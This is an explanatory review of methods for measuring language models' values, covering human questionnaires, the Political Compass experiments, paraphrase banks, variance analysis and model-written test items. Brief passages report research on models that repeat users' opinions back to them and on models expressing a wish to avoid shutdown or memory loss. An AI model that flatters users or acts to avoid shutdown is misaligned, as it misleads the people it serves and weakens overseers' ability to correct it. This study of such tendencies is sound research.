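# Alternatives to human questionnaires for measuring the values of language models

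## What goes wrong when a language model answers a human questionnaire?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The resulting chatbots advise people on work, health, family quarrels and politics, and their advice reflects priorities, such as candour over comfort or safety over freedom. Researchers who wanted to measure those priorities began with questionnaires that psychologists already used for people. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field that grew out of this approach. It defines a model's values as systematic patterns in its responses and makes no claim about inner experience.

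### How a questionnaire measures a value in people

A questionnaire consists of items, which are questions, statements or scenarios that a respondent answers and a researcher scores. An item about honesty might read, "I tell the truth even when it gets me into trouble." The respondent marks a Likert scale, a row of ordered options that often runs from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Several items are meant to measure the same attribute, called a construct, and the researcher averages them into one score. Some items are reversed, so that agreeing with them indicates less honesty ("A small lie does no harm"). The researcher flips these answers before averaging, so that a 2 becomes a 4. Someone who marks 4, 5 and 4 on three direct items and 2 on a reversed one gets an honesty score of 4.25.

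That number means something only because of earlier work. Psychologists give draft items to a sample of the people for whom they intend the test, look at which answers rise and fall together, discard the items that do not fit, and repeat. They also collect scores from a norm group, a representative sample that shows whether 4.25 is high or ordinary. Behind the averaging stands a simple model of how an answer comes about:

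Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the answer to item i, ξ is the respondent's true standing on the construct, αᵢ is the item's baseline, the factor loading λᵢ is how strongly the construct affects the answer, and εᵢ is noise. The equation assumes that the respondent has a fairly stable attribute, that this attribute causes the answers, and that the respondent understands the items much as the original sample did. It also assumes that small details such as the exact phrasing add only noise, which averaging removes.

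Researchers commonly test a language model by reformatting the questionnaire's items as prompts. They either read the chosen option from the generated text or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Both methods produce a self-report, meaning a model's answer to a direct question about its own values or tendencies. Many prompts also impose a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the offered options and may not abstain.

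### What counts as a good test

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same score. If a model scores 4.2 on honesty today and 2.9 tomorrow, the test is unreliable for that model. Validity is the harder requirement that the test measure what it is supposed to measure, and psychologists gather several kinds of evidence for it.

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. For example, a questionnaire on honesty and an assessment of models' free-form advice should rank the same models highest. Discriminant validity is low agreement between measures of constructs that theory treats as distinct, so an honesty score should not simply duplicate a politeness score. Criterion validity is agreement between a score and the behaviour it is meant to represent, so a model with a high honesty score should admit its mistakes more often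 than one with a low score. All three are hard to judge because of method variance, the part of a score that comes from how questions are asked or answers are scored. Two questionnaires can agree merely because a model tends to pick option 4 on both.

Free-text answers must be scored, and at scale the scorer is usually an LLM judge, a language model that labels or rates another model's output. Judges are cheap and fast, but they have their own biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) lists known preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own output.

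### The Political Compass experiments

The experiments in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) strongly contradicted the assumption that phrasing adds only noise. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 one-sentence propositions about the economy, society, religion, sex and the respondent's country, such as "All authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic coordinate (left to right) and a social coordinate (libertarian to authoritarian), with negative numbers for left and libertarian.

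By February 2024, twelve papers had given this test to a language model. Ten used prompts designed to make the model pick exactly one option, and only three checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompt.

Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the 62 propositions with the four options but without telling them to choose one. The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, a Mistral derivative called Zephyr, and two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An answer was valid if it picked a single option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions, and the two Mistral versions to 75.8% and 71.0%. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion;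 63 set out arguments on both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 were refusals. Most of these answers had content that the test's four options could not record.

The study then used four increasingly strong prompts to force the models to choose an answer. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label. The strongest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Both GPT-4 versions still gave few or no valid answers. GPT-3.5 complied on at least 80.6% of the propositions, and one Mistral version complied every time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompts included threats. A forced score therefore depends partly on how a model reacts to a particular kind of order, which has nothing to do with politics.

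In the third experiment, the team kept the options and the forcing prompt fixed and varied only the opening question, using ten versions with the same meaning. They tested the two models that had complied best, a Mistral 7B version and a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored (-1.5, -1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (-3.2, -4.4) when told to state its opinion. Mistral moved from (-3.6, -5.2) to (-6.0, -3.5) after a similarly trivial change. Each shift covers about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the test's own website placed them in 2020. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout, so the rewording changed their exact positions but not their broad label. Individual answers were less stable than the averages. GPT-3.5 agreed under one phrasing and disagreed under another on 23 of the 62 propositions,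 and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

The last experiment removed the multiple-choice options and used ten new templates to request texts such as blog posts, opinion pieces and podcast statements from the same two models, with an instruction to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified each text as agreement, disagreement or neither. Two authors labelled 200 texts by hand, and GPT-4 matched their labels on 99% of the Mistral texts and all of the GPT-3.5 texts. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions, and neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

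Such one-way changes look like an effect of the format. A real difference in outlook should change answers in both directions, since the test contains propositions from both sides. The changes still affected the political result, with between 67% and 85% of them, depending on the model and the axis, going towards the right or the libertarian end. Free-text answers were also unstable. Across the ten templates, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

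Based on these findings, Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models in the settings where people use them, running extensive robustness checks, and making local claims instead of global ones. For example, the evidence supports the local claim that "this version of GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with these propositions when it wrote blog posts", but not the global claim that "GPT-3.5 is left-libertarian".

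Newer models have since replaced all ten that were tested, and the phrasing and free-text experiments covered only two of the ten. Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that more thorough training would make later models steadier. Non-answers have become rare under a strict reply format. Contreras could read 99.96% of some 258,000 questionnaire answers from 25 models, though his items concerned conversational habits and personality, which are easier topics than politics. Results still depend on the format of the question. In the same data, the models' rankings on agree-or-disagree items were unrelated to their rankings on scenario items aimed at the same tendency, with an average correlation of -0.07.

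### Does a test calibrated on people carry over?

If a future model gave the same answer under every phrasing, its score would be reliable but might still not mean what a person's score means. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers need fresh evidence before assuming the two mean the same thing. They compare giving a model a human questionnaire to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

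In the calibration described above, psychologists estimate the loadings λᵢ on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model does not belong to that population, so the loadings may not hold for it. The construct may not hold either, because psychologists derived it from the behavior of people with bodies and social lives, and models may differ from one another in other ways. For example, anxiety could be a meaningless dimension for a model, and some dimension that matters for models could have no human counterpart.

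The formal requirement is measurement invariance. Take two respondents with the same true standing y on the construct. Their answers should follow the same distribution whichever group g they come from:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the cumulative distribution of the answers X. If this fails between people and models, anyone who sets a model's score beside a human average is comparing two different quantities.

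Sühr and colleagues give the example of an item about being inventive from a 60-item test of the Big Five, the standard five-dimension description of human personality. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which means that open-mindedness accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. When the researchers ran the test 100 times on GPT-4, the loading fell to 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for only about 6%, and the item did not reach the customary threshold of 0.30 on any of the five dimensions. They had to leave 18 items out of the analysis because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way in every run.

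This case illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it, because loadings come from differences between respondents, and 100 runs of one model are more like one person taking a test 100 times than like 100 people taking it once. That person's answers would not vary much with open-mindedness either. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is open to dispute, and they report that invariance also failed in earlier work that used personas to create variation. Their main point, that anyone who applies a human test to a model has the burden of showing it is valid there, does not depend on this example.

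Reversed items are also why a human-looking average is weak evidence. If a model answers 4 to every item on a test where half the items are reversed, half of its answers are scored as 2 and its average is 3. Human averages on such a test range from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample, so a model that ignored the content of every item would look like a fairly typical person.

### The case for questionnaire profiles

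Some researchers report evidence that questionnaires can be reliable and valid for language models. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related attributes. Reliability and validity statistics need varied answers, so the team presented each item in 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies, five introductions to the item and five versions of the answer scale. One biography mentions mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter, and the prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched it.

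Models without instruction training answered unreliably. For the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a model answers items meant to measure the same trait (1 is perfect), ranged from -0.55 to 0.67. Instruction-trained models of the same size averaged in the middle to high 0.90s. Convergent validity was also strong, with GPT-4o's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlating at 0.90 on average. That average exceeded the correlations between different traits by 0.48, above the study's threshold of 0.40 for discriminant validity. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a difference of 0.28, fell short of the threshold. In tests of criterion validity, the larger instruction-trained models mostly reproduced the human pattern, in which, for example, agreeableness scores fall as aggression scores rise.

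The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and limits the claim to some models "under specific prompting configurations". The variation in the data comes from the prompts, which include biographies, so the statistics show that a model can keep an assigned character consistent over hundreds of items, but not which values it expresses without one.

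The criteria are also weak, because they were mostly other questionnaires answered by the same model in much the same format, where method variance is most harmful. The team did find that assigned personalities carried over into social media posts, which is closer to behaviour, but again the behaviour of a character. In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says the method lets researchers "test how well it can predict behaviour in the real world". That test is still necessary, because a highly reliable questionnaire may not predict behaviour. Contreras built a very reliable one whose scores barely tracked human ratings of what the same models did.

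Much of the apparent conflict between the two camps arises because they varied different things. Ye and colleagues distinguish studies that treat a model as a population of simulated respondents from studies that treat it as an individual whose answers should stay consistent. Serapio-García and colleagues did the first and Röttger and colleagues the second, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. Reliability also depends on the subject of the questions. In the studies that Ye and colleagues review, models are generally more reliable on personality than on political opinion, and at least one study found value orientations that held across paraphrases and translations. Instability is therefore a risk to check for each model and each topic.

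### The defects, and the designs proposed to repair them

Röttger and colleagues measured two defects, sensitivity to phrasing and the lack of room for a qualified answer. The earlier studies that Contreras and Ye and colleagues survey add several more. Answers shift with the order of the options. Models show acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. They also show social desirability bias, a tendency to give answers that make them look good, and this bias grows with the model's capability. Their answers often don't cluster into the constructs that human answers form. Published questionnaires may also have been in the training text, in which case a model can reproduce a familiar answer. A Likert scale also lets a respondent give every value a 5, which hides the priorities that researchers want to measure.

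Nine proposals respond to these problems, each aimed mainly at one weakness.

| Proposed design | Main defect it targets |
|---|---|
| Item banks with many wordings | A score that hangs on one phrasing |
| Machine-written items | A small stock of human items, possibly present in the training text |
| Realistic queries with pre-rated replies | Questions that ordinary users never ask and whose purpose is obvious |
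| Coded free text | Fixed options with no room for a neutral or qualified view |
| Dilemmas | Ratings that let a model endorse every value at once |
| Repeated pairwise trade-offs | Ratings with no common unit for how much one outcome outweighs another |
| Tests under social pressure | A single answer that may not survive a challenge |
| Checks of words against actions | Self-report with no link to conduct |
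| Comparison across methods | Scores that mix the construct with method variance |

Fixing one defect in a questionnaire can create another. For instance, letting the model answer in free text removes the forced choice but introduces a judge with biases. For every design in the table, we therefore ask which defect it fixes, what new validity problem it creates, and how much of this researchers have tested.

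## Does asking in many wordings give a stable answer?

If a score depends on how a question is worded, researchers can ask the question in many wordings and average the answers, much as psychologists average over questionnaire items. This is easier to do at scale with a language model, because a researcher can ask it fifty versions of a question in fifty separate conversations, so that no answer influences the next.

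### Building and using a bank of wordings

The first step is to produce paraphrases, which a language model can write more quickly than people can. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 five times for 20 paraphrases of each statement, deleted blanks and duplicates, and drew 50 from the rest. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) contains a stricter instruction for the generator to keep the intent, numbers, named entities and every requirement, and not to answer the question. Researchers can also make one kind of change at a time. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) separates synonym swaps from changes of sentence structure, and Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 small changes in 11 families.

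The next step is to check that each paraphrase still asks the same question. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 write questions on value-laden topics, with about five paraphrases of each, and then read all the English paraphrases themselves. They removed three of the 657 on controversial topics because the meaning had shifted slightly, and found no such shift among the 396 on uncontroversial ones. They paid 546 annotators to judge whether sets of Chinese, German and Japanese paraphrases all asked the same thing. Tran measures how well each kind of change preserves meaning. Haller and colleagues did not check whether their paraphrases kept the same meaning, which matters for their results below.

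Researchers can reword a test item or its template, meaning the instruction and layout around it. For example, they can change the item "I tell the truth even when it gets me into trouble" to "I am honest even when honesty costs me", or change the instruction "How far do you agree?" to "Give your opinion of this statement". Röttger and colleagues reworded the template in this way in their ten versions. Every item on a test shares one template, so a template that nudges a model towards agreement shifts all the answers together. An odd wording of one item affects only that item, and its influence on the total shrinks as the test gets longer.

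In a fully crossed design, every item appears in every template, with the answer options in each order, and the researcher samples several replies to each prompt. Twenty items, ten templates, two option orders and three samples require 1,200 calls to the model. The researcher then flips the scores of reverse-worded items, averages the scores for each template, and reports how much the averages differ between templates.

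### How much the average improves

Leaving option order aside, the uncertainty of the average has three parts:

Var(average) = σ²(item)/n(items) + σ²(template)/n(templates) + σ²(residual)/(n(items) × n(templates) × n(repeats))

Here σ²(item) is the variation in scores between items, σ²(template) is the variation between templates, and σ²(residual) is all remaining variation, including randomness in sampling replies. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the average over unlimited items, templates and repeats.

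Suppose the item variance on a five-point scale is 0.16, the template variance is 0.25 and the residual variance is 0.50. These invented numbers illustrate how best to allocate 200 calls to the model.

| Items × templates × repeats | Calls | Item part | Template part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 × 10 | 200 | 0.008 | 0.250 | 0.0025 | 0.51 |
| 20 × 1 × 100 | 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.250 | 0.00025 | 0.51 |
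| 20 × 10 × 1 | 200 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.19 |
| 5 × 40 × 1 | 200 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.20 |

With a single template, running ten times as many repeats barely reduces the standard error, because repeats leave the variance between templates unchanged. Spreading the same 200 calls over ten templates cuts the standard error by almost two thirds. Using 40 templates but only five items brings no further improvement, because the small number of items then limits precision.

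The residual in the formula also includes the interaction between item and template, which is how well a particular template suits a particular item. Repeating the same prompt does not reduce this interaction. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses a fuller rule that gives each source of variance its own term and divides that term only by the number of conditions actually averaged. If all of the 0.50 in the example were interaction, the one-template design would have a standard error of 0.53, and the ten-template design would stay at 0.19.

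Repeating one wording can give a false impression of reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows this with a simulated case in which an LLM judge gives the same score every time a scoring instruction is repeated word for word, but rephrasing the instruction produces scores with a variance of 0.175. The paper proposes scoring each of 210 responses under three phrasings, and in simulations this recovered the phrasing variance on average.

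Some of the template variance cancels when the aim is only to rank models. A template that raises every model's score by 0.3 does not change the ranking, but one that favours some models over others can. Researchers cannot count on much cancellation. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work on accuracy tests, which found that templates' scores on one model correlate only weakly with their scores on another.

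*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) estimated these components from real data, though for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the reported number. Averaging over more templates (which the study calls wrappers) raised reliability, but averaging over more items did not. The 36 templates were combinations of two sets of six, so they were not 36 independent draws. Treating them as independent gave a reliability coefficient of 0.629, while the correct analysis gave 0.257. The same problem affects any large bank of templates made by combining a few openings with a few endings.

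### Evidence on rewording the question

Moore and colleagues found more stability than earlier critics had led them to expect. Their collection has about 8,000 questions, counting translations, on more than 300 topics chosen for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. They tested GPT-4o and several open models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3 in two sizes each. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each option. Their inconsistency score is the average distance between the answer distributions for all paraphrases and the central distribution closest to them. It is 0 if every paraphrase gets the same answer and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between support and opposition.

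By this measure, models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least as consistent across paraphrases as the 81 people who answered the same kind of test. The comparison is probably biased in the models' favor, because Moore and colleagues had option probabilities for the models but only choices from the people. If a model's support for an option drops from 51% to 49%, the measure records almost no change, but if a person's equally weak preference shifts in the same way, it records a complete reversal.

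Consistency also varied by subject. Moore and colleagues compared answers to related questions on one topic, a harder test than paraphrase, using a score that rises as answers become less consistent. The larger chat version of Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to complete reversal, and 0 on women's rights. It averaged 0.19 across all American topics, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants. Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as national parks, which suggests that a questionnaire limited to such topics would overstate how settled a model's values are.

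Haller and colleagues got a much less reassuring result with more paraphrases and fewer questions. They took seven attitude statements from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and made 50 versions of each. One statement reads, "Someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures." They kept the instruction to answer yes or no fixed, so only the wording of the statement varied. For each version, they divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

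The standard deviation across paraphrases, averaged over the seven statements, ranged from 23 to 37 percentage points in the five instruction-trained models. It was 30 points for the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, and 23 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so the larger model was less stable here. The standard deviation also varied widely between statements. For the 405-billion-parameter model, it was 1 point on whether punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them, and 47 points on whether digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks.

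Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Moore and colleagues removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, asked about specific topics and used about five paraphrases per question. Haller and colleagues used unscreened paraphrases from an older generator and asked about broad attitudes. Some of the variation they found may therefore be a reasonable response to a different question. In one of their examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model switched from "no" to "yes" when "innocent individuals" became a person who "has not committed any crime". The two phrases are close in meaning, but "innocent" can also mean not convicted by a court.

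Haller and colleagues also tried to make each answer steadier. They showed the model an elected Swiss politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 other political questions, then had it predict that politician's answer to the target statement. Repeating this with many politicians reduced the 405-billion-parameter model's spread from 30 points to 11.5. Replacing the real answers with random ones also reduced the spread, to about 20 points, so part of the gain came from showing the model what a valid answer looks like. The score also now measures how well the model predicts Swiss politicians' real answers, rather than how it answers an ordinary user.

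### Evidence on changing the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point answer scale. They kept the questions the same but listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the number of an option or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts in score were often larger than the standard deviation between 15 countries' human answers, which was 0.114. Researchers use studies of this kind to identify which country a model most resembles, so an error of that size could change the result.

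The team then tested preferences less directly by having the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters to express opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on long-term versus short-term orientation but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also had a large effect on some dimensions and little on others. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales had smaller effects, all below 0.09.

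A bank of paraphrases with one fixed layout would miss all of this. Khan and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Moore and colleagues, because a model can give stable answers when a question is reworded but still change them when the options are reordered. The crossed design should therefore also vary option order, response format and scale length.

Results also depend on how the model's reply is generated. Under greedy decoding, a model always produces the most probable next fragment of text, so it repeats itself almost exactly and looks perfectly reliable. Under sampling, which chatbots normally use, it draws fragments according to their probabilities. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares the two methods on 143 questions from the World Values Survey, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a Mistral model reasoned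 before answering, its mean squared difference from average American answers was 0.188 under greedy decoding and 0.022 under sampling. On the same measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. The model was therefore much further from Americans than Germany is from Iran under greedy decoding, but much closer under sampling.

Libovický also tested whether models' answers to different questions are correlated in the same way as people's. For example, someone who wants a larger public role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for models, and measured the distance between the resulting tables of correlations. This self-correlation distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations,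 but about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. The Mistral setup that came so close to the American averages had a distance of 1.62.

A model can therefore give a stable average answer to each item even when the relationships between its answers are wrong. Most models produced correlations that were too strong, as if they followed a simplified stereotype of each outlook. The measure treats repeated runs of a model like separate people, which is the assumption that Sühr and colleagues had to defend, and all four models are small. But it does test whether the items form the constructs that the score is based on, which averaging over wordings cannot do.

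### How many wordings and repeats are enough?

The number of wordings needed depends on how much the answers vary and how precise the score has to be. Haller and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation. With a spread of 30 points across paraphrases, a standard error of 5 points takes (30/5)², or 36, paraphrases. The digitalisation statement, with its spread of 47 points, would need about 88, while the statement on punishing criminals would need only one. A fixed rule of ten paraphrases per item would therefore be too many for some items and too few for others. A pilot with a few wordings gives a first estimate of the spread. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) generalises this reasoning into a procedure for estimating how many randomly sampled, meaning-preserving prompts are needed for a meaningful result, and applies it to five leading models.

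Running every combination can be expensive, and Maia Polo and colleagues offer a way to avoid it. Their method, PromptEval, tries a small share of the template–question pairs, chosen so that each template and each question gets about the same number of trials. It then fits the equation

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where Yᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answers question j correctly under template i, θᵢ is how favourable the template is, and βⱼ is how hard the question is. The fitted equation fills in the untried pairs and so gives an estimated score for every template. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, this recovered the distribution of scores across 100 templates for the cost of two ordinary runs. A researcher can then report the median, or the score that only 5% of templates fall below.

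In a test of values, Yᵢⱼ could be 1 when the answer favours the value being measured. But Maia Polo and colleagues validated the method on tasks with right answers, and the equation assumes that a template pushes all questions in the same direction. Khan and colleagues' results make that doubtful for values, since the same change of role moved some cultural dimensions a lot and others hardly at all.

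*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives a rule for when to stop repeating an identical prompt. More repeats add little once the average variance within an item, divided by the number of repeats, is far below the variance of the item averages. The number of repeats needed depends on what the researcher wants to know. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refuses a harmful request. One reply matched the majority verdict of 20 replies 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 95% of the time. Libovický needed about 100 samples for a stable mean squared difference from human averages, and several hundred to compare whole distributions of answers. Most of the studies he reviewed had used between one and ten samples.

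### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging over many wordings removes errors that differ from one wording to the next, but not a bias that all the wordings share. For example, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, based on forced choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues put similar comparisons to the same model on a four-point scale with no neutral option and again found unequal preferences. When they used a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. A thousand paraphrases of the four-point question would have produced a very precise ranking of countries without revealing that GPT-4o chose the neutral answer when it was available. The conclusion depends on whether the scale includes a neutral option, which paraphrasing doesn't change.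 The neutral answers are not necessarily more accurate, since a model may have learned to give the safe reply.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, estimated how large such format effects can be in more recent systems. He asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory between conversations, in five question formats. Three models gave too few usable answers to be included in the main analysis. Of the variance that distinguished the remaining models, 87.6% depended on the combination of model, outcome and format, and only 12.4% held across formats. Hung calculated that a dependable profile of a model's preferences, with a coefficient of 0.80, would take about 38 formats. This was a short independent project with one wording per format, so some of the 87.6% may be wording noise. Averaging paraphrases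 within one format would not reduce the rest.

A mean can also describe an answer that the model almost never gives. On Haller and colleagues' scale from 0 to 100, a standard deviation cannot go much above 50. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model had a standard deviation of 47 on digitalisation, which is possible only if most wordings produced a near-certain "yes" or a near-certain "no", with at least a sizeable minority of each. Its mean must lie between about 33 and 67, which looks like mild uncertainty even though the model took firm and opposite positions depending on the wording. Reporting the share of wordings on each side, or plotting all 50 results, would show this split.

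Paraphrases that change the question make a consistent model look erratic. The change can be subtle. Moore and colleagues contrast asking whether the government *should* provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants with asking whether doing so is its *responsibility*. A person could sensibly say yes to the first and no to the second. Researchers have to screen out such paraphrases before seeing any answers, because discarding paraphrases for producing unusual answers would itself make the spread small.

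Any set of paraphrases, however good, is a sample from a population of prompts that researchers have to choose. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three styles of prompt as a sample of commonly used strategies, but those styles were picked by a researcher, not drawn at random. Wordings written by a language model may be tidier and more alike than what people type. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) is somewhat reassuring, since human-written and machine-written prompts led to similar scores in most of its comparisons, but it studied embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers and don't express opinions. Researchers can instead take templates from real user requests, as the free-text benchmark IssueBench does. The right population also depends on the claim. An average over typical requests suits a claim about typical users, while a developer worried about rare failures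 needs to look at the few per cent of wordings that give the worst results.

Defenders of the design can reply that the spread is itself a finding. If a model's view of digitalisation reverses when the question is reworded but its view of punishment does not, the researcher learns which view the model expresses consistently. This is a good reason to publish the spread for each item as well as for the whole test. Researchers could then also compare the model's instability with that of people, who are more consistent on some topics than on others.

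But a small spread can have a trivial cause. The lowest average spread in Haller and colleagues' comparison was 1.9 points, for the untuned version of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter open model, when it had the politicians' answers as context. In that setting OLMo answered "no" to every question, which reversed items would reveal.

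## Can language models write the test items?

Rewording a question doesn't make it cover a new topic. Fifty versions of each Political Compass proposition would not show whether a model resists being switched off, because none of the propositions is about that. New items take people a long time to write, so researchers began having language models write them.

The most obvious advantage of using language models to write test items is that they can produce many more of them. The Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire on human values, has 57 items, while one of the generated sets described below has 12,310. New items also avoid the problem that the tested model may have memorised existing questionnaires, and they can cover behaviour that psychologists never had reason to ask people about, such as flattering a user or avoiding shutdown.

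### Generate, filter, check

Much of the later work follows the method of *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). The team described a tendency, such as a wish to avoid being shut down, and had a language model write statements that someone with that tendency would accept or reject. A second model estimated how well each statement fitted its label, and the team kept the best-fitting ones. Crowdworkers then checked samples for relevance and correct labelling. They agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more often than they agreed with the labels of comparable human-written sets. The team produced 154 datasets this way.

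Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them, and training on human feedback made models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. These findings are historical, because newer models have replaced all those tested.

High agreement on labels shows that each statement matches its description, but not that the statements together cover the tendency. Keeping only the clearest statements may also leave many that are similar. Most of the items were short and had fixed answer options, so the format problems that Röttger and colleagues measured two years later apply to them too. In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe how fixed tests of values become less useful after publication, because the items leak into training text and newer models score so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

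More recent generators write whole situations. A situational judgment test describes a realistic predicament and asks the respondent to choose between courses of action. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier research that found faking answers is harder on these tests than on Likert scales, and that social desirability distorts the results less.

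In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) built such a test for models that give advice. They began with 260 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rewrote each statement as advice. For example, a claim about seeing an opponent's point of view became a recommendation to do so. The team reviewed all the results by hand and dropped statements that make no sense as advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, which left 155. Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each remaining statement, each with one action that supports the statement and one that opposes it.

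Three people checked each of the 2,480 scenarios and removed the 218 that at least one of them objected to. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the team also gave them 100 scenarios with shuffled statements. The checkers rejected 87, and the other 13 happened to fit their new statements. This is good evidence that the remaining items test the statements they are supposed to test.

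Ten more people then chose the better action in each scenario. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking. Across 25 models, even some of the strongest went against the human majority in 15% to 20% of the scenarios where that majority was clear. Where people were evenly split, a single model's repeated replies still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average.

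The 15% to 20% figure applies to scenarios that Gemini wrote. The researchers' prompt told it either to make one action preferable or to make the choice ambiguous, so the mix of easy and hard cases reflects the prompt rather than what users ask. The models being tested had to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences, because most of them frequently hedged without that rule. This is still a forced choice, though in a more natural setting. Generating the scenarios was cheap, and the whole project spent only about $1,000 on calls to commercial models. Human judgments were harder to obtain, and 550 raters supplied some 23,000 of them on which action was better. Related projects have produced dilemmas and a 300-item questionnaire written specially for models.

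### Aiming new items at the model

Jiang and colleagues respond to ageing tests with GETA, a system that writes new items while the test is running. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that lets examiners compare people who answered different questions. Each test-taker has an ability, a. Each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, c, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

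p(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b)))

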